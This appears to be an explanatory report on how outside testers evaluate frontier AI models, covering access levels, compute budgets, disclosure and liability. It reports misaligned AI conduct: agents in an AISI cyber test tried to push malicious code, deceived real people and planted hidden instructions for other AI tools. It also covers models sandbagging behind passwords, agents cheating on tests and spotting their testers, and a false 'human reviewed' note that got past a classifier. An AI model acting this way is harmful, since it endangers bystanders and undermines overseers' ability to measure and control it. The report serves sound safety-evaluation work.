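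### Documents, staff and earlier versions

Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and its detailed content rules, including specific requests that the model should refuse. As they worked, the testers could also see the scores that Anthropic's classifiers gave each message, so they could tell which changes came closest to getting through. An attacker without this access learns only that a message failed. The testers discovered, for example, that adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content could get it past the classifier. Anthropic fixed this, and it redesigned the safeguards after the testers found a more general attack.

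OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for biological misuse. AISI confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies had provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

This kind of access can make a model look easier to misuse than it is. OpenAI pointed out that real attackers would not have the monitor's reasoning, the design details or an account that the company had promised not to ban. By the end of the work, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system and set off many warnings along the way. So the tester can conclude that a well-informed expert could break the safeguards, but not that a novice could work out how to do it. A novice could still use an attack that an expert had published.

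Information about training helps testers interpret scores. If the developer removed virology papers from the training data, a low score on questions about viruses is expected, and the next step is to test whether fine-tuning or a search tool would fill the gap. A high score can mislead if the test questions were in the training data and the model has memorized the answers. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had told outside testers more than basic facts, such as which subjects the training data included and excluded.

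The developer's own test results show whether an outside tester has missed something. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it asked OpenAI for assurances and published a summary of them. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results, and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR could not verify these statements and said it had assumed they were true. For the novice question, an assurance like the last one could matter more than weeks of extra testing, because the tester would learn that nobody inside the company knew of a better way to get the dangerous answer. But it would be of very little use if the company were careless or dishonest. Full internal reports and transcripts would let the tester check.

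Testers also need to talk to company staff, who can answer follow-up questions that documents leave open. OpenAI's technical teams met AISI's about once a week between May and August 2025 and built special versions of the system in response to what AISI found. Anthropic was in daily contact with testers during the most important periods. The prime minister's idea of embedding experts inside the companies would extend this contact.

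Access to earlier versions of a model lets testers see how it has changed. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, during training. If a checkpoint from before the safety training explains a dangerous task and the finished model refuses, the training has probably hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. If each new checkpoint does better at the task than the last, the tester can warn the developer before the model becomes dangerously capable. Old versions are also useful after release, because another tester can't repeat an experiment on a model that the company has withdrawn.

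### Scaffolds, sandboxes and Inspect

A language model on its own can only produce text. To work as an agent, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model a goal, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. The scaffold determines which tools the model can use and how much information it retains during a long task. Charnock and colleagues note that changing the scaffold can significantly change the same model's performance.

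A novice with access to an agent could ask it to search the scientific literature, run analysis software and keep track of a project over weeks. A tester who only gives the bare model written questions will miss these abilities and may report that the model is weaker than the product people will use. An agent may also be able to add to its tools. In October 2026 AISI published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information, which matters if the main protection is the makers' control over who can use those tools.

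It makes sense for testers to ask for the developer's scaffold, since developers know their own models best, but that scaffold isn't always the strongest. OpenAI now has a guide that helps outside assessors set up Codex, its coding agent, and gave METR the guide for the GPT-5.6 test. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, the model's estimated time horizon was under an hour, compared with about two hours and 40 minutes in METR's own scaffold, so a tester who had only tried Codex would have reported a much weaker model. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different kind of work, and it couldn't use exactly the same tasks for both scaffolds.

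Small details of the interface also matter. The API that METR used for that model lacked a setting for requesting several answers at once, so METR's scaffold used more tokens for each action. To keep the test fair, METR raised the token limit to 32 million per attempt, its highest up to then.

Testers also need a safe place to run agents. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that when a model writes a command during a test, the scaffold runs it in a sandbox. Testers must decide how realistic to make the sandbox. A sandbox with no internet connection is safer, but the agent can't look anything up, so a "no" to the novice question would apply only to a model without a search engine. An open connection makes the test more realistic but risks an incident like AISI's in July 2026.

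Capable agents may find ways out of a sandbox even when the tester doesn't leave one open. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has built SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests in which an agent tries to break out of one sandbox and a second, stronger one contains it if it succeeds. Agents can also work out who is testing them. In April 2026 AISI described an agent that, despite precautions, identified the institute by name from inside a sandbox and reconstructed some of its research activities. An agent with that knowledge may not behave as it would for a novice.

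AISI publishes much of its tooling, including Inspect, which it released in April 2024. Inspect manages prompts, tools and long conversations, and can have one model grade another's answers. A tester can write a task once and run it on many models. Before such software existed, each team had to build its own sandboxes and connect its own agents, and other teams found the results hard to reproduce. AISI added a collection of ready-made evaluations in November 2024 and a sandboxing toolkit in August 2025. Since June 2026 it has also published an *Engineering Playbook*, a guide to the wider infrastructure that evaluation needs.

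The AI Security Institute reported that Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then gave up its own framework, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. Other government institutions also use Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed code to it. Outside groups have written extensions for different kinds of sandbox and for searching agents' long transcripts.

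A shared tool like Inspect gives developers one less reason to refuse access, since they can support one tool instead of a different one for every tester. But Inspect can only use what the developer's interface provides, so testers won't have log-probabilities or the full chain of thought if the API doesn't return them.

### The three levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues

Because there are so many separate items to negotiate, "access" can mean very different things in different agreements. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three standard packages, each covering access to the model, information about it and time to work. They linked the packages to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining it precisely.

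| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box: an API before release, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, switches for the filters | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning on the tester's data, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | White-box: adds full access to activations, gradients, logits and filters, and fine-tuning towards a goal the tester defines |
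| Training data | Subjects and sources left out, subjects included that could be misused, intended behaviour, areas covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Same as AL1 | Adds a detailed breakdown of the data, and how the developer selected it and made it safe |
| Set-up in use | Standing instructions to the model, its tools and permissions | Adds the configuration of tools and data connections, and the settings for generating answers | Adds the design of the scaffold, including how it filters outside sources |
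| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Adds a detailed description of the methods | Adds full reports, transcripts and analysis of how well the safeguards work |
| Safeguards | A list of them, the design of filters and refusals, and figures on performance | Same as AL1 | Adds the thresholds that trigger filters, safety training data, and rules on staff access |
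| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, or new models that pose little systemic risk | Releases with a significant jump in capability | Step changes in capability, releases that depend on the result, or cases where privacy tools make white-box access safe |
| Standard in the EU code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

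A tester with AL1 could report whether the model without safeguards gave a novice usable help under the prompts and tools they tried, and how often the safeguards blocked such help. With AL2, they could also report whether the model still failed after fine-tuning, and better estimate how often it would comply. With AL3, they could add whether they had found signs inside the model that it was withholding knowledge. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 supports only basic assurance, so under their scheme a developer shouldn't rely on it for a model much more capable than its predecessor.

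The scheme is inconsistent in places. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as giving testers minimal time and AL2 as giving them longer, but they set the same minimum of 20 business days for both. Even that is generous by recent standards, as AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. AL1 is also described as giving only "minimal" information, but it includes the design of the filters and figures on how well they work, which the paper elsewhere classes as "substantial".

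AL2 is also a composite. Charnock and colleagues call it the state of the art because companies have provided its parts on different occasions, but they give no example of an evaluator who received all of them at once. They still think frontier companies could offer AL2 now, using controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements to manage the risks. For AL3, they found that nobody outside the developers had yet tried white-box testing on a closed model, so the evidence for its benefits comes from models with public weights.

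Researchers define the levels of access differently. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) adopted the three levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI report that Google supported, but moved the raw chain of thought and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) from AL1 to AL2. A contract that promised "AL1 access" could therefore include or exclude the reasoning testers need to spot a model that is deliberately underperforming, so it would be safer for the contract to list each item the tester will receive.

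Companies can also mix levels of access. A developer that doesn't want to discuss its training data could offer deeper access to the model, and one in a hurry could provide log-probabilities so the tester needs fewer attempts. But Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access can't always replace another. Documents won't help much with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, and deep access is of little use to a tester without time to use it.

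AISI's published arrangements from 2025 span two access levels. AISI had helpful-only models and could switch the filters on and off, which is AL1 access, and it also had Anthropic's classifier scores, which are part of AL2. Neither company mentioned log-probabilities or fine-tuning. This access suited AISI's task, which was mainly to break safeguards. A firm conclusion that a model could not help a novice would require more access.

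To answer some questions, testers need access to the company as well as the model. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was reassured that OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught the model misbehaving, but worried that future models might learn to avoid being caught. METR said a traditional test before release cannot settle this, because the tester would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

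## How much do results depend on access, time and budget?

Two testers with the same access to the same model can reach different conclusions because one can afford to let the model work for longer. Researchers know more about the effect of budget than about the effects of access or time, mainly because anyone with a model can raise the spending limit and run the same tasks again, while only the developer can grant deeper access or an extra month.

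### Larger compute budgets

An AI agent uses tokens whenever it reasons, writes a command or reads a result. Testers usually stop it after a fixed number of tokens, which keeps the test affordable and makes models easier to compare. In July 2026 AISI warned that these limits can make a model look less dangerous than it is (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

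AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested models on capture-the-flag challenges, allowing up to 50 million tokens for each. The models solved about 8% of the challenges only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. A tester with a lower limit would have counted those challenges as failures.

The gap looks larger when AISI converts the scores into a time horizon, which it measures at an 80% success rate rather than METR's 50%. For the strongest models, the horizon rises from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million.

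These estimates are rough. In May the AI Security Institute (AISI) said the longest task in its suite would take a human 12 hours, so unless it has since added longer ones, the 14-hour estimate exceeds anything it tested. It also said Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a 2-hour horizon at that budget. AISI may have taken the July figures from a trend line across several models. For the two newest models, testers would probably learn more from longer tasks than from a bigger token budget.

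The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Using the 2.5-million-token limit, AISI had estimated that time horizons for cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which would shorten the doubling time by more than a third. A government that relied on tests with the lower limit would underestimate both what models can do and how fast they are improving.

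AISI also found a likely reason for the effect. It compared 78 of its own challenges with 211 of METR's software tasks, and in both sets the tokens an agent needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished "The Last Ones", AISI's 20-hour simulated attack on a company network, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

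AISI had already seen this pattern in March, when it worked with the security company Irregular. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gave a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase takes between four and five doublings, so each one adds about 5 points, and the next 5 points would require a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI warned that it could not fully separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, and that its samples were too small to give precise success rates.

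### Where extra compute added little

The technical paper behind the July briefing, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, reports more mixed results. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public tests, with five attempts at each task under each set of conditions, and reused AISI's data from two cyber tests. For the public tests, they compared performance at the budgets testers normally use with performance at a much higher limit.

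| Test | Usual budget (upper end, in tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
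| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

HealthBench is the clearest case of a larger budget achieving almost nothing, even with a roughly 600-fold increase. AISI thinks more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see if it crashes. A model giving medical advice has no similar way to check its answers. So an assurance firm testing a hospital's chatbot may not need budgets as large as AISI's, although a different scaffold might still improve the model's performance.

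In the briefing, AISI reported a much bigger gain for software engineering, about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The table shows a smaller gain because many testers already use budgets well above 1 million. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

Performance also depends on what the tester tells the model. In half of the runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added about 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The cyber tests always gave feedback on success, which is fairly realistic for hacking because an intruder can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. Such feedback would be much less realistic for the would-be weapon maker, who has no one to mark the model's answers.

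In a July note on metrics, METR (2026) sensibly suggests that a single score is fine when extra spending barely changes it, but that the score has to account for spending when performance keeps rising. Testers can apply this rule only if they have tried more than one budget.

### What repeated failures can prove

A large budget per attempt is of limited use if the tester makes only a few attempts. Suppose a model has a fixed probability p of succeeding each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all n attempts is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, testers set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

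p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound, which gave the earlier figures of about 14% for 20 refusals and 1% for 300. McFadyen and colleagues made five attempts at each task under each set of conditions, and if all five fail, the bound is 45%. Five attempts can be enough to compare models across a hundred tasks, because the errors partly average out, but they are far too few to show that a model can't do one particular dangerous task.

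Even 300 failures may not be reassuring, because an attacker can also try repeatedly. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100). To be confident that an attacker with 100 attempts had less than a 5% chance of success, a tester would have to show that the success rate per attempt was below about 0.05%, which would take roughly 5,800 failures in a row. The calculation assumes that the attacker can recognise a success and that the developer doesn't close the account first.

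Repeated attempts quickly become expensive. In the March study, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens. At the average price, 300 attempts would cost $3,000 for one task and about $213,000 per model for all 71 challenges that McFadyen and colleagues used. The real cost could be higher, since a failed attempt often uses its whole token budget. AISI could afford that for an important model, but many assurance firms could not. AISI has since released optstop, a free tool that stops a test once the result is precise or stable enough.

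The formula also does not account for flaws in the test. If a missing tool makes the task impossible, the model will fail all 300 attempts whatever its ability. The 1% bound applies only to the model, prompt, scaffold and budget tested, and somebody with a better method might succeed on the first attempt.

In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A tester who counts successes without reading transcripts may therefore credit a model with skills it doesn't have, and running more attempts won't correct the mistake.

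### Models that hide their abilities

If a model deliberately underperforms, the statistics are almost useless, because its failures no longer show what it can do. Testers hope deeper access will help them catch this sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does. The researchers, from AISI, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up a contest between two teams of three or four people.

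The red team made five altered versions of the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Two of them sandbagged on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, they had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test, showing that they were hiding an ability. The other three were honest, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the blue team. The blue team then had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

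In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the models' activations. After 160 person-hours, it had classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. In the second phase, it could also train the models, and after another 80 person-hours it had two of the five right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

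| Method | What the tester needs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and changing prompts | Outputs only | Missed a sandbagger and made honest models look suspicious |
| Probes for deception | Activations | Pointed to one sandbagger on many tests, but gave false alarms |
| Training on a correct answer from the same test | Fine-tuning | Restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but sometimes improved honest models too |
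| Training on other tests, or training against refusals | Fine-tuning | Did not reliably reveal or remove the sandbagging |

The blue team could not reliably identify the sandbagging models from their outputs alone, because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model and their wrong answers looked like real mistakes. Probes worked better, but unusual behaviour in the honest models interfered with them, and the blue team found the probe results hard to interpret and trust.

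Training on the test itself was the most useful method, and a single correct example was enough. But it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because a model that improves after training on an example may have been hiding the ability or may just have learned from the example. The difference matters to a tester who wants to know whether the model is deceptive, but may not matter to one who only wants to know how dangerous it could become.

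The results support giving testers fine-tuning access, though less strongly than the table might suggest. The blue team started the second phase with everything it had learned in the first, so the improvement may partly come from the extra time. Taylor and colleagues studied only one blue team and ten altered models, five of which came from an easier practice game. They also warn that a model with a password may be easier to unlock than one that developed its own reasons for sandbagging. On the other hand, the game may have been harder than a real case, because the red team trained the behaviour in directly and there was no scheming in the chain of thought for the blue team to find.

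The method would also be awkward to use for the biological weapon question. Somebody would have to write a correct answer to a dangerous question and train the model on it. Training on harmless subjects instead may not work, because in the game a model could stop pretending on one test and keep pretending on another.

### What METR learned from private evidence

Access to a company's documents can change an outside tester's judgement even if the tester never uses the model. Anthropic publishes a risk report with some passages removed and shows METR a fuller version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. In that section, Anthropic argues that its models, including Claude Mythos 5, are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that its monitoring and other protections would probably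 limit the harm from several kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic also concedes that the models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

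The private version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their overall verdict stayed close to Anthropic's, but they had less faith in one of the reasons for it. That matters for the next model, because a company can't rely on its models' limited abilities for long when those abilities are growing.

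Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

METR got much deeper access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research too much for anyone to manage. Anthropic had announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

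In its public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below 2 and Anthropic thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to 2.

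In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews can't show how much the deeper access added, because they cover different risks. The differences between the public and private versions of the same report are better evidence, because they show what an outsider would have missed.

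Readers still can't check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and tell readers when they depended on redacted evidence. Even researchers at METR and Anthropic, who had access to that evidence, remained unsure how to read much of it because it had several plausible interpretations.

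Redaction sometimes matters less. METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR said that, apart from a few exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Seeing private evidence doesn't necessarily make a reviewer more favourable. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR saw non-public material for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim.

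### How long testers get

Developers rarely publish how long outside testers had access to a model. Charnock and colleagues found arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days, and concluded that testers were still getting days rather than weeks. AISI and Apollo Research, for example, had days to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR reported in October 2026 that a three-week review had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents.

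Charnock and colleagues argue that more time would let testers design methods for a particular model, fix faults in their set-up and repeat surprising results. This is plausible, but they don't measure the effect. A proper experiment would give similar teams the same model for different lengths of time and compare what they found.

The studies of budget and sandbagging at least suggest what testers can't do on a short deadline. The blue team had 160 person-hours, equivalent to four people working full-time for a week, and misjudged four of the five models. Its opponents were trying to fool it, which developers normally don't do, but a real tester with a week would also have other questions to answer.

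Long attempts also take up much of the testing time. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that a model working on TerminalBench uses up to about 7.3 million tokens in 3.3 hours. At that pace, one attempt at "The Last Ones" with a limit of 100 million tokens would take about 45 hours. Speeds vary between models and tasks, and a tester can run many attempts at once. But a team with five days could fit in only two consecutive rounds, so if it found a fault in its set-up after the first, it would have only one more round in which to correct it.

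A developer can give testers more time by letting them start earlier, but they may then be testing a weaker model. Anthropic gave AISI two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier one got stuck in "Cooling Tower", while the later one became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. If AISI had tested only the earlier version, it would have underestimated the later one, however much time it had. Testers therefore need some time with the version the developer plans to release, even if they do most of their work on an earlier one.

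## Why do developers and testers disagree about access?

A developer that gives an outside tester deeper access takes on most of the risk, while the public gets most of the benefit of a better test. If a tester loses a copy of the weights, the developer can't get it back. If the tester finds a danger that the company's own staff missed, the company may have to postpone a launch. Even a careful developer therefore has a reason to offer less access than the public would want, and outsiders struggle to tell whether its security objections are genuine.

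### Theft, secrecy and dangerous findings

The most serious objection to giving testers a model's weights is that they could be stolen. A thief could run the model without filters and train away its refusals. If hackers had stolen Claude Mythos Preview's weights, Anthropic's decision not to release the model would have achieved very little. The case for guarding weights is therefore partly about safety.

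A rival can also take much of a model's value without obtaining its weights. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. Knowledge of how a company trains its models is valuable too, and US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about Google's AI computing centres.

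Hurel and colleagues use both cases to illustrate the risks of outside access, but neither involved an outside tester. The alleged distillation went through OpenAI's API, and the Google case concerned an insider. Their closest example is LLaMA, a model that Meta let approved outside researchers download in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a good reason to keep the weights on the developer's computers, but not to refuse a test, since testers can still do most of their work there.

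A company that trusts a tester completely may still want to protect commercial secrets, such as how fast its research is going, from competitors who read the tester's report. Anthropic redacted METR's report for this reason. The redactions did not restrict the conclusions METR could reach, but they limited what the public could check.

Confidentiality agreements can usually protect such secrets, but METR works with several rival developers, and its staff can't forget what one company showed them before they visit the next. Hurel and colleagues suggest contract clauses that stop a tester from using a developer's secrets to compete with it, or from saving its model's answers in a form that would help someone copy the model. Developers would have to word the clause on competition narrowly, or it could keep a tester from working for anyone else.

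Testing also produces sensitive information. Criminals would want to know about a reliable way past a model's safeguards, and the developer will want to fix the weakness before anyone publishes it. Testers mostly accept this, and security researchers have long practised coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes later.

Developers and testers disagree about what should happen if a tester reports a problem and the developer does nothing. If the developer has no deadline to act, the tester may have to keep quiet indefinitely while attackers look for the same weakness. Hurel and colleagues propose that testers report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours, but they set no deadline for the developer to act.

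### The RUSI taskforce's matrix

RUSI set up its Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce to work out which of these fears apply to which kinds of access. It held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and also consulted people individually. The 39 experts who took part included evaluators, security specialists and staff from frontier developers. The taskforce's report, which Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026, covers tests of closed models by firms and independent researchers, so it isn't designed for a government body like AISI.

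They sort the risks into seven categories:

- model theft, by copying the weights or by distillation
- capability reconstruction, which means learning enough about a developer's methods to build something similar
- model manipulation, such as planting a backdoor
- jailbreaks, which get past the model's safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- credential compromise, when an attacker steals a tester's login
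- access persistence, when a tester's access stays open after the test has ended

Hurel and colleagues add weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the other risks. The Access–Risk Matrix pairs each kind of access with each risk. A rating is high if the access is a main route for the attack and the attack would be much harder without it. It is medium if the access helps the attacker significantly, and low if it helps only a little or indirectly. A dash marks a combination they did not rate.

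| What the tester can reach | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen login | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, to read | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, to change | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
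| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and scaffolding | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Suppose a firm asks to question an unreleased model through an API, and the developer worries that the firm will learn how to build a similar one. In the table, the risk of reconstruction through questions and answers is rated low, because the firm can find out what the model is good at and recognise its typical behaviour but learns little about how the developer trained it. The developer might watch for odd patterns in the questions, but this risk would not justify refusing access.

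Suppose the firm asks to read the weights. In the row for reading internals, the rating for theft is high, because somebody who can read the weights may be able to copy them. A high rating doesn't mean the developer should refuse, since Hurel and colleagues pair the risk with protections such as secure hardware, a system that blocks exports, background checks on the tester's staff and a duty to destroy data afterwards.

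An important weakness of the ratings is that they don't subtract what an attacker could do anyway. Question-and-answer access gets a high rating for jailbreaks, even though every paying customer of a released model already has it. Giving it to one more tester adds very little risk. Giving a tester a helpful-only model adds much more risk, but the matrix has no row for that.

The summary also doesn't quite match the table. Hurel and colleagues say that questions and answers, and evaluation data, carry the lowest overall risk, but each has at least one high rating, while configuration has none. They describe the ratings as indicative and admit that some of the threats are hypothetical, so the matrix is more useful as a checklist for negotiations than as a measure of danger.

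Its most practical finding is that developers need to manage logins and revoke access even after a simple black-box test, because stolen logins and lingering access make the other threats worse at every level. Hurel and colleagues consider access to computing infrastructure the hardest to detect and revoke. They recommend logins that expire automatically, contracts with an end date, and regular searches for dormant accounts. These measures can't take back what a tester has already learned or saved, but they are cheap and don't hinder the tester once the work is finished, so the two sides have little to argue about here.

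RUSI's main recommendation is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. To achieve this, Hurel and colleagues want developers, testers and policymakers to use the same names for levels of access, match the access to the purpose of each test, and agree on standards for granting, monitoring and ending it. They also want companies to share information about security incidents, so that later versions of the matrix can be based on real cases.

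The recommendations include a principle of data minimisation, under which testers should ask only for what a particular test needs. This is sensible for personal data or weights, but a tester looking for an unknown problem can't always say in advance which document will reveal it. The recommendations don't specify who decides when a tester and a developer disagree about what the tester needs.

### Delay and liability

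Charnock and colleagues' minimum of 20 business days is about four weeks. A developer with a finished model could lose sales during that time, and a competitor could launch first. Its customers would also have to wait, including security teams that want to use the model to find weaknesses before attackers do.

Testers can shorten the wait by starting on an earlier version of the model, as long as they also get some time with the final one. If nobody will delay the launch, testers can warn the public but can't do much to protect it.

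Voluntary testing makes this dispute worse, because a company that waits for its testers may release its model later than a less careful competitor. Developers might object less to a fixed testing period for all of them, since they could plan for it and nobody would gain by skipping it.

The legal worries are harder to separate from self-interest. If a tester reports a danger in writing, and the company releases the model anyway and somebody gets hurt, that person's lawyers could use the report to help show that the company knew. A cautious legal department might conclude that it is safer not to invite testers in. However, a company that invited them in and fixed the problems they found would have a stronger defence in court than one that never looked.

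Tests can also cause damage. An agent with its filters off might break into a stranger's computer, and the stranger could blame the tester for running the agent or the developer for building it and supplying it in that state. Hurel and colleagues suggest that contracts include liability waivers for good-faith research and a duty to report incidents. A waiver may stop the developer and the tester from suing each other, but it can't remove the right of a stranger who never signed it to sue either of them.

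### AISI's July 2026 incident

Developers can fairly ask whether outsiders are competent to handle dangerous models. AISI, for example, lost control of part of a cyber test. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, explains that staff were comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. They ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. They had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters.

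On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. They later found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 test runs, the earliest on 25 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI tools. One agent left accounts and notes in public, where later agents found and used them.

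Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs among Mythos 5's 43, or about one in five. This isn't a reliable rate, because the agents that reused another agent's accounts were not acting independently. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The agents had not broken out of their sandbox. They used an internet connection that AISI had deliberately given them, and AISI accepted much of the blame:

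- It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.
- Its general security monitoring caught the problem, but it had no system for watching this kind of test as it ran.
- It had not told the agents to leave real people alone.
- Some of its instructions contained errors that made the task look impossible by legitimate means.

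The errors in the instructions don't fully explain what happened, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. To study the model's role, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, so AISI might have had the same problem with a different model.

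AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work after making three changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and the environments around them. AISI described this as a first phase, with more work to do.

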